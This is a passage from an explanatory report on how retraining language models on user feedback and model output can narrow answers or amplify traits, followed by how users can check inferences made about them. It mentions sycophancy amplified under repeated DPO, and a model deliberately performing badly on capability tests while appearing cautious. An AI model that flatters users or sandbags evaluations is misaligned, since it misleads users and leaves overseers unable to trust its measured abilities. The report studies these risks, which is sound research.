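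They then had some models check each new rule against the eight original examples. Without checks, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight, depending on the model. With checks by a program that could apply the rules correctly, the average was 6.5 to 7.7. But the checks did not reduce the planted bias in any of the four models, because the original examples fitted both a rule with the bias and one without it. The researchers wanted the bias to grow, so this was a success for them. For a feedback pipeline, the result suggests that checking lessons against users' original reactions would remove lessons that contradict those reactions. Checking would not show whether the Python user liked the brevity or the code, since the click fits both.

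In another experiment, models invented acronyms in each round by imitating the previous round's list. When 4 of the 20 acronyms in the first list were common English words, about 94% were common words by the end. Passing on only the acronyms that were not common words kept the share at 25%. A filter can therefore limit a bias if someone has noticed it.

The last experiment is the closest to a feedback pipeline. Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each request, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained Llama-2-7B on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. Over repeated rounds, the answers grew much longer than those from ordinary RLHF, while their win rate against the starting model rose. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length and kept the win rate high, but a stronger instruction made the answers less helpful.

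Iterated learning may not explain this result. If the judge favoured long answers, as many do, training repeatedly on its preferences would lengthen answers regardless of the trained model's own assumptions. The experiment does show that a judge's preference can build up over rounds of training when no user is there to object.

### Ten generations of retraining

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the most ambitious test with retraining in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each on 50,000 passages written by the previous one. Every generation started from the original model, so each learner had the same prior, as the theory requires.

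In the LLaMA-2 runs, irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7%, and the models began to write words like "wringed". Rare sentence constructions lost most of their variety, but common ones did not. Guo and colleagues also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a second set of runs, which began with perfectly regular artificial text, it fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The two sets of runs began with very different text but ended with similar scores, as the theory predicts.

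Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation made no real difference, with a final score of 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions held the score at 0.48. So selection preserved structure only when it favored useful text.

The study's statistics need caution. It reports standardised effects of 1.87 to 4.27 from only five runs per condition, when researchers usually call 0.8 large. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. Structure scores averaged 0.47 at their peak and ended between 0.29 and 0.33 in all five runs. Unless the runs varied widely at the peak, that drop would give an effect several times larger than the reported 1.87. The abstract also presents an R² of 0.94 as a close match between the models and human data, but the caption of the relevant graph gives it as the fit of a line to the models' own results. The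 direction of the changes is believable because both models showed it, but their exact size is much less certain.

None of these studies measured beliefs about users. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tracked grammar and vocabulary in models trained on ordinary text, with no feedback. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) concludes more generally that repeated generation gradually shapes content to suit models instead of people.

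### Where feedback pipelines differ

The theory fits best when one unchanged model keeps rewriting its own notes about a user. The prior is then the same at every step, and if the system has thrown away the original reactions, the model has nothing to check the notes against.

The theorem fits retraining less well, because retraining can change the prior. If a developer keeps training the same model on its own lessons, a prior of 0.7 for brevity may become 0.8 in the next round. The theorem then no longer predicts where the chain will stop, and the chain could go well past the original prior. A developer might also use a different company's model as the interpreter in each round. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* calls it an open question what happens when learners have different biases. Mixing models could plausibly weaken a bias that only one of them has,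 but not a shared bias toward tidy, concise answers.

Language models are also only roughly Bayesian, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, so the exact figures in the two-hypothesis example are not forecasts for any real system.

The biggest difference is that real users keep reacting, and their reactions are new evidence that can move a chain away from the prior. But users can react only to the answers the assistant gives, which depend on what it already assumes. Suppose a developer wants 20 clicks on detailed answers, and users click on 0.6% of answers, as in the Google logs. The developer needs about 3,300 answers if every answer is detailed, but about 67,000 if the assistant has come to prefer brevity and only one answer in 20 is detailed.

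Clicks on short answers cannot fully replace the missing clicks on long ones, because a user may give six lines of Python a thumbs-up even if they would have been happier with a page of explanation.

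## What do experiments on self-training show?

In a self-training loop, developers repeatedly train models on data that earlier models wrote or selected. Researchers have run many of these loops, and the role of people in them varies widely. In the simplest loops, models learn only from earlier models' text. In others, a stand-in for users chooses among answers in each round. These loops are closer to a feedback pipeline, and they fail in a different way from the simplest ones.

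### Training on nothing but model output

The best-known warning about self-training comes from experiments with no human in the loop. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. Then they repeated the process.

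Researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on real text reduced it from 115 to 34. Training later models only on model-written text then raised it by 20 to 28 points, so these models had still learned part of the task. But their writing got visibly worse, and by the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages.

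Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. Models first lose rare content. Later, their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has an unusual style, and each model learns from 1,000 of its predecessor's answers. The chance that none of those answers has the style is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once the style is missing from the data, no later model can learn it. Even models that copied their data perfectly would eventually produce only one kind of answer. If 70% of the first answers were short and the rest long, the chance of ending with only short ones would be 70%. Real models also add errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and training is imperfect.

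The way a model generates text can speed up the loss of rare material. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. In a later review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) warn that cautious generation settings remove rare material before the next model can learn from it.

In another version of the experiment, each generation also received a random 10% of the original text. Performance then declined only slightly.

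### Keeping the original data

Developers normally keep their old data when new data arrives. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both loops that replaced the data in each round and loops that added to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size.

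The models became worse at predicting unseen stories from the original collection when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones. Replacing the old stories with a larger and larger set of model-written ones slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so the benefit came from keeping the original stories and not just from having more data.

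They explain the difference with a chain of linear regressions, in which each model fits a line to noisy data from the one before. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds at most about 1/*i*² as much error as the first round, because new data make up a shrinking share of the total. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, the total added error is at most about 1.65 times the first round's, however many rounds there are.

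Adding new data to the original dataset protected image models less well. Models trained on photographs of faces still got worse, though more slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "original" data there came from models. Keeping the first dataset keeps later models close to it, whatever it contains. If it consists of lessons that an interpreter got wrong, later models will keep those mistakes.

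A self-training loop can also lose variety without becoming less accurate. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found this when they trained models on logic expressions, which they used because a program can check whether they are correct. Fresh data slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

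In a 2026 review, Xie and Hu still treat collapse as inevitable when models train only on model output, and recommend keeping enough real data in every round. They also warn that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. In their mathematical analysis, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that grow without limit, while other researchers include any lasting loss of quality or variety. Keeping the original data seems to prevent unlimited error growth in language models, but only reduces the loss of quality or variety.

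Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works in mathematics and code, where a program can check answers, and degrades where no such check exists. No program can check whether the Python user wanted brevity. The survey also describes a study in which nine models revised drafts of literary translations. They mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and moved the text towards their own habits instead of correcting its errors. A model that rewrites answers for users could easily do the same.

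### When users choose the output

In feedback pipelines, users' reactions help decide which of a model's outputs go into the training data. Similarly, the image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a public training dataset, contains the enlarged images. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each new model trains on choices like these.

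Let *p*ₜ(*x*) be the probability that the model in round *t* produces output *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be how much users value it. A user sees *K* outputs and chooses *x* with a probability proportional to e^*r*(*x*). With two outputs, this is the usual reward-model rule. If *K* is very large and the next model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, its probabilities are

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) e^*r*(*x*) / *E*ₜ[e^*r*],

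where *E*ₜ[e^*r*] is an average that makes the probabilities add up to one. Repeating this from the first model, *p*₀, gives

*p*ₜ(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) e^(*t* *r*(*x*)).

RLHF with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model has a very similar solution. Its ideal result is proportional to *p*₀(*x*) e^(*r*(*x*)/β), and the two match when β = 1/*t*. Choosing outputs and training on them is therefore a form of preference optimisation, even without a reward model, and each round weakens the penalty that would normally keep the model near its starting point.

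Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and users who see one of each choose the short one 62% of the time. The theory then gives these shares of short answers:

| Rounds of training | Users choose from two answers | Users choose from very many | Very many, with half the training data original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 78% | 92% | 61% |
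| 10 | 93% | 99% | 61% |

A modest preference for short answers makes nearly all answers short because each round of training applies it again. When users choose between two answers, the result would be the same if 62% of them always preferred short answers and 38% always preferred long ones. Long answers become rarer with each round, so users who prefer them increasingly have to choose between two short ones.

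Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average reward rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance, and that this variance shrinks to zero. The loop improves the outputs by making them less varied, and it cannot produce anything better than the best outputs the first model could produce.

The researchers demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model made 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 that scored well on a chosen reward. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate the images. The researchers then rewarded images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever their class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the classes' shares became steadily more unequal. In a feedback pipeline, a judge that rewards clear answers could similarly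 reduce the share of subjects that are hard to write about clearly.

When original images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose. But Wei and Zhang (2025) found in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that adding limited real data did not protect a model from simulated attackers who manipulated the choices.

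### Several models and changing tastes

An interpreter and an assistant may train on each other's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied pairs of models that do this in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. In the theory for a single model, more human selection always brings the model closer to what people want, but with two models it can have the opposite effect.

In their example, one model writes captions and another makes images from them. People select captions that mostly point in the right direction. The captions change the images, which change the next captions. At the point where further training would change neither model, the captions are worse with more human selection than with less. But with the numbers in the example, repeated training would not lead to this point, because a typical small departure from it grows about 1.6-fold each time both models update in turn.

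A larger simulation, whose results matched the theory, is better evidence. More selection for one model improved that model, but it made the other worse when the two were closely linked. Better feedback on an assistant might therefore harm the interpreter, although the simulation used simple numerical models.

Users may change too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extended the theory to users whose tastes move towards what a model shows them. They represent taste in round *t* as a list of numbers, *w*ₜ, with one number for each kind of content. After each round,

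*w*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) *w*ₜ + β × (the average content of the new model's output).

Here β is the speed at which tastes change, not the RLHF penalty. The researchers prove that if a model trains only on what such users select, any item with a large enough early advantage can become the only one the model produces and the only one users want.

In their main experiment, which again used CIFAR-10, simulated users started with a preference for aeroplanes. Over 20 rounds, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When users started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data came from the original images, both runs stayed close to an equal mix.

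Changing tastes probably contributed little to that takeover. The researchers set β to 0.01, so the users' original taste still had a weight of 82% after 20 rounds. The users also started with a complete preference for one class, and Ferbach and colleagues had already found that a takeover can happen when preferences are fixed. The newer experiment shows that selection can narrow output while tastes slowly change, but not that the change causes the narrowing.

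The theorem about original data also covers much less than the experiment suggests. It guarantees a single stable outcome only if the selected data make up a small enough share of the total, which at the experiment's settings means less than one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues say their bounds are worst cases, and the runs with 10% selected data are much more useful as evidence.

Their most practical result is that the choice of original data matters as well as the amount. They wanted each of four classes to make up at least 8% of the output. When half of the training data was an even mix of original images, all four classes were below that level after 20 rounds. When only a third was original images, in a mix designed to protect those classes, all four stayed above it. A developer worried about losing detailed answers could likewise add examples of them instead of more data of every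 kind.

### When badly served users leave

Losing variety (model collapse) and gaining a bias are separate problems. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own versions of US political news. Its output leaned further to the right with each round, even when they limited collapse. They also found that the bias and the collapse involved different groups of neurons.

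If a model serves a group badly, that group may stop using it and supply less data for the next model. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this with news articles from left- and right-leaning outlets. Over three rounds, they reduced the share of training prompts from the disadvantaged, left-leaning group from 40% to 22%. A classifier then counted how many of the model's continuations leaned right, where an unbiased model should score about 50%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

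| Training | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from the last model, on model-written text | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Continued from the last model, on real articles | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Restarted from the base model, on model-written text | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Restarted from the base model, on real articles | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The bias grew most when the researchers kept training the same model on model-written text. Restarting training reduced the growth but didn't stop it. In the news task, keeping all earlier data only slowed the growth, and deliberately generating and selecting more text from the shrinking group worked better. In a creative writing task, keeping all earlier data worked nearly as well as using real data.

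It is less clear how much the departing users mattered. In a similar test with Llama 2 7B, the score reached 74.0% when the left-leaning share shrank and 74.6% when the share stayed fixed and only the prompts were new. Most of the increase must have come from training on model-written text. The left-leaning share also shrank on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model served users. Wang and colleagues say they simulated feedback because researchers cannot get preference data from working products.

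A smaller trial with DPO gave a different result. The researchers formed preference pairs using only a text coherence score, and the rightward lean fell slightly during continued training, from 63.1% to 61.3%. Repeated preference training does not increase every bias. A trait is more likely to grow if the preferences reward it, directly or by correlation.

### Seven traits over repeated rounds

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of whether traits grow. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The researchers gave models a trait, trained new models on the first models' output, and measured whether the trait became stronger.

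They used seven traits:

- *bliss*, a mystical and effusive tone
- *lucky*, a superstitious optimism
- *hopelessness*
- *sycophancy*
- *misalignment*, such as advice to put a whole bonus into one start-up
- *misanthropy*, a cynical view of human nature
- *NVIDIA bear*, pessimism about the chipmaker's shares

GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 questions for each trait on a scale from 1 to 100, and also scored their coherence. The team counted a trait as amplified if, in any round from the fourth onwards, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

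In supervised fine-tuning, each new model started from the original one and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. Traits mostly persisted or faded. The bliss trait, when introduced with enough examples, lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Growth was rare and easy to disrupt. The lucky trait grew when the researchers introduced it with 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round.

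They repeated some of the runs that had shown growth, using the same first model but new random choices in later rounds. The growth returned in 5 of 10 runs for sycophancy and in none of 10 for lucky. When they also retrained the first model, the growth never returned.

In another set of runs, models wrote standalone documents instead of answers, which is closer to how model-written text spreads online. The team tested three of the traits on four models. Only 12 of 270 runs (about 4%) showed amplification. Some of these were easier to reproduce than the supervised results, but when a trait grew, the text usually became much less coherent. In one extreme supervised run, the model scored close to the maximum for luckiness while producing mostly rows of emojis.

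Under continual DPO, by contrast, the lucky and blissful traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Each round trained the latest model further, with its own answers as the chosen ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Coherence scores often stayed fairly high, though sentences became much shorter. This makes the growth more dangerous, because the model still appears to work.

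When each round of DPO restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The only exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then the growth stopped after the second round.

Roe and colleagues explain that imitation is a lossy copy of a fixed target, while continual DPO keeps pushing the model away from its original behaviour. The formula from Ferbach and colleagues roughly illustrates the difference. If the same preference *r* applied in every round, one round of ideal DPO would give *p*₀ e^(*r*/β). Each continual round uses the latest model as its reference, so *t* rounds would give *p*₀ e^(*t* *r*/β). Restarting would give *p*₀ e^(*r*/β) every time.

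Roe and colleagues still worry about repeated updates on user feedback because users may consistently reward the same trait. They consider sycophancy a likely case, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. Another trait they mention is caution, which could hide the fact that a model is deliberately performing badly on tests of its abilities. They recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another and tracking unwanted traits that people tend to rate highly.

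The experiment included no users, so it does not show that users would cause this growth. The latest model's answer automatically won every comparison. Real users disagree with one another, rarely react, and might reject a trait once it becomes extreme. The training sets were also small, the requests had no follow-up messages, and most of the evidence comes from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 model families.

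### What carries over to user feedback

None of these experiments includes a whole feedback pipeline, in which people react to answers, an interpreter writes lessons, developers retrain the assistant, and people react again.

| Experiment | What stands in for users | Does it react to the retrained model? | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Nothing | No | None |
| Ferbach and colleagues, images | A classifier's scores | Yes | None |
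| Wei and colleagues | A simulated taste that changes | Yes | None |
| Wang and colleagues, news | A fixed schedule of departures | No | None |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | A rule that the latest model wins | The rule never changes | None |

Other systems cover other parts of the loop. Meta's experiment with heart reactions had real users but no written lessons. *OpenClaw-RL* used written hints, but its users were simulated, and it measured how quickly the assistant satisfied them, not whether it picked up traits they hadn't asked for. Cursor retrains on real reactions, but its account focuses on whether the product improved. There seems to be no published study of the whole loop, though someone may have run it, most likely inside a company.

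Wholesale collapse is unlikely in such a loop, because users keep sending new requests and reactions, and developers can keep their earlier data. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, keeping even 10% of the original text greatly reduced the degradation. Users would also complain quickly if an assistant began to write nonsense.

Narrowing is more plausible, because it can continue while answers remain good and users fairly satisfied. The growth of a particular trait under continual preference training is also more plausible. Both depend on a consistent preference across rounds. Real users may be too divided to supply one, but an interpreter that attributes every ambiguous click to a preference for brevity can. If a developer builds preference pairs from that interpreter's lessons, the shorter answer will win every comparison. The automatic winner in Roe and colleagues' experiment is therefore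 a reasonable model of this kind of data, though an unrealistic model of users.

Restarting from the original model would probably help, but it would remove only the effects carried forward in the weights. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, the preference passes from one model to the next through the selected answers, so a fresh model that learned those answers thoroughly would acquire it anyway. This may be why the one restarted version of DPO that amplified a trait used a large dataset and a constant learning rate. A developer who restarts the assistant but keeps the lessons about brevity would train the same preference into every new version.

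## Can users check what was inferred about them?

A mistaken lesson about brevity can persist through every restart of training unless somebody notices the mistake. A developer could show the Python user the sentence "you prefer concise answers with runnable code" and ask whether it is true. This sometimes works, but people also agree with descriptions that contain no information about them.

### Putting reasons into words

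Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that guesses the reasons behind people's choices, states them in words and lets people correct them. It prepares for a subject such as films in four steps:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of films and gives five reasons why someone might choose each film over the other.
2. The model groups these reasons into about 50 themes and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth, humour and suspense.
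3. The model compares films two at a time on each dimension, and a statistical fit turns the comparisons into scores.
4. A second model represents each film's description as 4,096 numbers, and a regression finds the combination of numbers that best tracks each dimension.

A choice between two films can then be described by ten differences, *u*₁ to *u*₁₀. If a person gives the dimensions weights θ₁ to θ₁₀, the first film's score exceeds the second's by θ₁*u*₁ + … + θ₁₀*u*₁₀, and the usual reward-model rule converts that difference into the probability that the person chooses the first film.

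Suppose the first film scores one unit higher on suspense and one unit lower on humour, and the films are otherwise equal. For someone with a weight of 1.2 on suspense and 0.4 on humour, the weighted sum is 0.8 and the probability of choosing the first film is 69%. The language model supplies only the list of things that might matter, and the person's own choices set the weights. Twenty choices can provide useful information about ten weights, but very little about 4,096.

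Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, they fitted the weights to 19 of a person's choices, used them to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for each choice.

About 150 people in each experiment gave no feedback beyond their choices. For them, the named dimensions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, compared with ten random combinations of the same 4,096 numbers. This is the clearest evidence that a model's prior about people can help, because the choices came from real people and the model proposed the dimensions without seeing those choices.

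Random combinations are a weak baseline, though. The named dimensions beat principal components analysis on dilemmas but only matched it on films. This standard statistical method finds the ten directions along which the options vary most, without asking a model for reasons. The team also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure, actionability and clarity, which resemble the lesson from the Python click. These captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and the team did not test them on people.

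### Letting people correct the guesses

The other participants also saw the system's guesses. After each choice, the system picked the three dimensions on which the two options differed most and stated what the choice seemed to show. After choosing just one very funny film over a solemn one, someone might read that they love humour. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change its level on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

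The system then refitted the weights to suit both the choices and the feedback. It looked for the weights θ that minimise

−Σ ln *P*(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − *m*‖²,

where the sum runs over the person's choices and *m* holds the preferences they had affirmed or selected. The λ term keeps the weights small. The μ term pulls them towards what the person said, and a larger μ pulls harder.

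At the end, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their feedback and one that used only their choices, without knowing which was which. The table shows how much the feedback improved accuracy and how strongly participants preferred the summary that used it. Preferences are on a six-point scale, where positive values favour that summary.

| Task and type of feedback | Accuracy, best settings (points) | Accuracy, settings behind the summaries (points) | Preference for the summary with feedback |
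|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

There are two accuracy columns because the researchers had to set μ before the experiment to show people their summaries. They later found better values, usually smaller, by tuning on some participants and testing on others.

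Feedback helped most when the system had seen few choices, and helped less as it saw more. That is encouraging for products whose users rarely react, but these participants were paid to answer up to three questions after every choice, far more than most users of an assistant would tolerate.

### Preferred, but no more accurate

Affirming and removing statements about films did not improve accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries. At the settings used to produce the summaries, only one of the four gains in accuracy was statistically significant, the 1.8 points for affirming and removing statements about dilemmas. People preferred the summary with feedback in all four cases, and about twice as strongly on films as on dilemmas. A developer who had only these ratings would conclude that feedback was most useful on films, where it had improved prediction least.

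One likely reason is that people recognised their own answers. Someone who has just said several times that they like suspense will probably be more convinced by a summary that puts suspense near the top.

Alternatively, the summaries may have been right and the test of accuracy too narrow. In the film task, people chose what they would rather watch at that moment, and someone in the mood for a comedy may still be correct that they generally prefer serious drama. In that case, the feedback accurately described a general preference that 20 choices could not show.

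The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Participants also gave higher accuracy ratings to predictions based on their feedback, but they saw each prediction before saying anything about the two options, so it may have influenced them. The experiment never checked the predictions against choices participants had already made.

### Why people recognise themselves

People tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate, a tendency called the Barnum effect or the Forer effect. In 1948, Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later, he gave them all the same written profile, taken from a newsstand astrology book, and presented it as based on their answers. It included statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On average, the students rated its accuracy at 4.30 out of 5.

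*Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* lists features of a description that strengthen the effect: positive content, a scientific-looking source and a professional procedure. A profile that an AI system compiles from someone's conversations could easily have all three.

In an experiment reported in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), 238 people answered questionnaires, played a simulated investment game and then read made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. People who received flattering predictions judged them more valid, personal, reliable and useful than people who received unflattering ones. Those who believed the predictions attributed to AI also tended to believe the ones attributed to astrology.

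People can also interpret a vague statement to fit what they already believe. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) describes users who did this with fortunes from chatbots. One put off resigning because the fortune matched worries they already had.

Forer found that people can agree strongly with a description that contains nothing specific to them. A user's agreement therefore cannot show that a lesson depended on the user's reaction, and labelling the lesson "confirmed by user" would make laundering harder to detect.

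People may agree with what a model writes about them because it is specific and true, so the comparison does not show that inferences about users are uninformative. The Barnum effect is also a poor explanation for the film result. Both film summaries used the same ten dimensions and layout, so neither was much vaguer than the other, whereas Forer's students had no second profile to compare with theirs.

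A developer can measure how much agreement comes from vagueness by including decoys. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) did this with 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A model answered questions as if it were each participant, and the participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them. On questions the participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers from a persona with deliberately opposite views averaged 2.27. A persona with random values still averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some participants said its answers were nice, or general enough to suit anybody. The chats therefore added about 1.1 points over random values, much less than the 4.83 alone would suggest.

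### What people made of their own inferences

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. One model extracted facts from up to 100 recent conversations per person, and a stronger model inferred things the person hadn't stated. For example, it might estimate someone's salary from their job as a software engineer at Google. An average of 208 messages per person produced 411 inferences. The researchers generated these inferences for the study rather than retrieving ones ChatGPT had stored.

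Participants explored the inferences and the messages behind them. Each then rated 12 inferences, except for one person who rated 11. Participants chose half of these as ones that stood out to them, and the system added others that it classified as especially sensitive.

Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate and were more curious than distressed, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising caused the most discomfort, with an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for those that were neither. Participants also saw little value in the system having 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate.

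The system's mistakes show that users can supply context a model often cannot get from the log, such as why they pasted a piece of text. The system treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. It inferred that another participant was interested in acting because they had brainstormed for a course on acting for business. It also mistook a single request for a habit, and the participant who made it wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time."

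When asked what they would want to do about such inferences, participants described several controls:

- correct or withdraw a wrong inference
- keep an accurate inference but restrict its use
- let an inference expire once the task is over
- see the messages that produced it
- approve any sharing with other companies

Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences about them to improve later conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools acting on their behalf (2.34) using them. They were not asked about training other models on the inferences, which is often the purpose of the lessons a model draws from user feedback.

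The 77.2% figure is not an estimate of the system's overall accuracy, because neither the participants nor the system picked inferences at random. There were also no decoys. Suppose people accept a share *t* of true inferences and a share *f* of false but plausible ones. If they accept a share *a* overall, the share that is really true is

*q* = (*a* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

If users accept 77% of all inferences and 95% of the true ones, the share of inferences that are true depends on how often users accept false ones. It is 76% if they accept one false inference in five, but only 49% if they accept three in five. Showing some users inferences drawn from other people's histories would give a rough estimate of how often they accept false ones.

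Most of these inferences were about people's own lives, which they know well. It is harder for users to check an inferred reason for a thumbs-up, because someone who clicked without a reason in mind may accept the first sensible reason they read.

### What asking costs

Asking users to check inferences takes up their time. Monteiro and colleagues allowed half an hour for the survey in which people rated 12 inferences in detail. Even at ten seconds each, reviewing all 411 would take more than an hour, and new ones would keep arriving. The researchers recognise this problem but leave open how to balance asking users often against relying on standing preferences that ignore context. A developer could instead ask about a small random sample, which would be enough to estimate how often the inferences are wrong but would leave most of the wrong ones uncorrected.

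The people who answer will also differ from those who don't. Fifteen of the 18 participants used language models daily, and they rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5. In a real product, the users who open a page of inferences about themselves are probably more interested in AI or more worried about privacy than other users. Anyone who left because the assistant kept misunderstanding them won't see the page.

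Asking users whether an inference about them is correct can change their answer. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, people who received fake feedback that they had performed below average later rated their general memory lower than the other groups rated theirs. Fake above-average feedback had no clear effect. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy* reports that people accepted overly positive feedback more readily than overly negative feedback. Users may therefore accept flattering inferences more readily, but an unflattering one can still affect what they believe about themselves.

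One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues seems to have changed his mind in this way. On a values questionnaire, he had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2, apparently because he had never mentioned it. After reading the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. But a change of mind is not always a mistake, since another participant realised that she had misread some of the survey questions and that the model had interpreted them correctly.

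### Better questions

Developers can reduce these problems by asking questions where "yes" is not the easy answer. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, having users choose a level improved accuracy on both tasks, by 2.3 and 2.6 points, while having them affirm or remove statements helped on only one. Levels may work better because someone who mildly likes humour can say so, instead of accepting or rejecting the claim that they love it. However, the system pre-selected a level, and leaving every level unselected would put less pressure on people to agree.

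Asking people to choose between rival interpretations is a stricter test. Yun and colleagues showed each participant two charts of their values without saying how each chart was made. One was based on the participant's questionnaire answers and the other on the model's reading of their chats. Fifteen of the 20 participants chose the questionnaire's chart, and five chose the model's. If participants had seen only the model's chart, many of the fifteen might well have called it accurate.

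For the Python answer, the rivals would be brevity, code, praise and courtesy. The developer should list them in random order, make them equally flattering and include "none of these". The rivals also need to be equally familiar because, as the film summaries show, people may favour whichever one repeats what they have already said.

People may also be better able to check the model's interpretation if they think about themselves before seeing it. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell which advertisements targeted their own personality. Those who had only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, compared with 83% for those who had also answered a short questionnaire about their own extraversion, even though nobody told them their results. The developer could likewise ask the Python user what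 was good about the answer before showing them the interpreter's lesson.

A developer could also ask users to predict their own next choice. The Python user might say whether they would want the next script with or without an explanation. The interpreter would make a prediction too, without seeing the user's. The assistant could later offer both versions, in random order, and record which one the user picks. If the user picks the explained version, the lesson about brevity has failed to predict their choice, even if they agreed with it a week earlier.

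## What tests can developers run?

A developer can test whether a lesson came from a user's reaction by changing the reaction and running the interpreting model again. Other tests check whether a lesson predicts behaviour, matches what the user is known to want, or stays sound during training.

### Swapping the reaction

This procedure, called a swap test, keeps the conversation fixed and has five steps:

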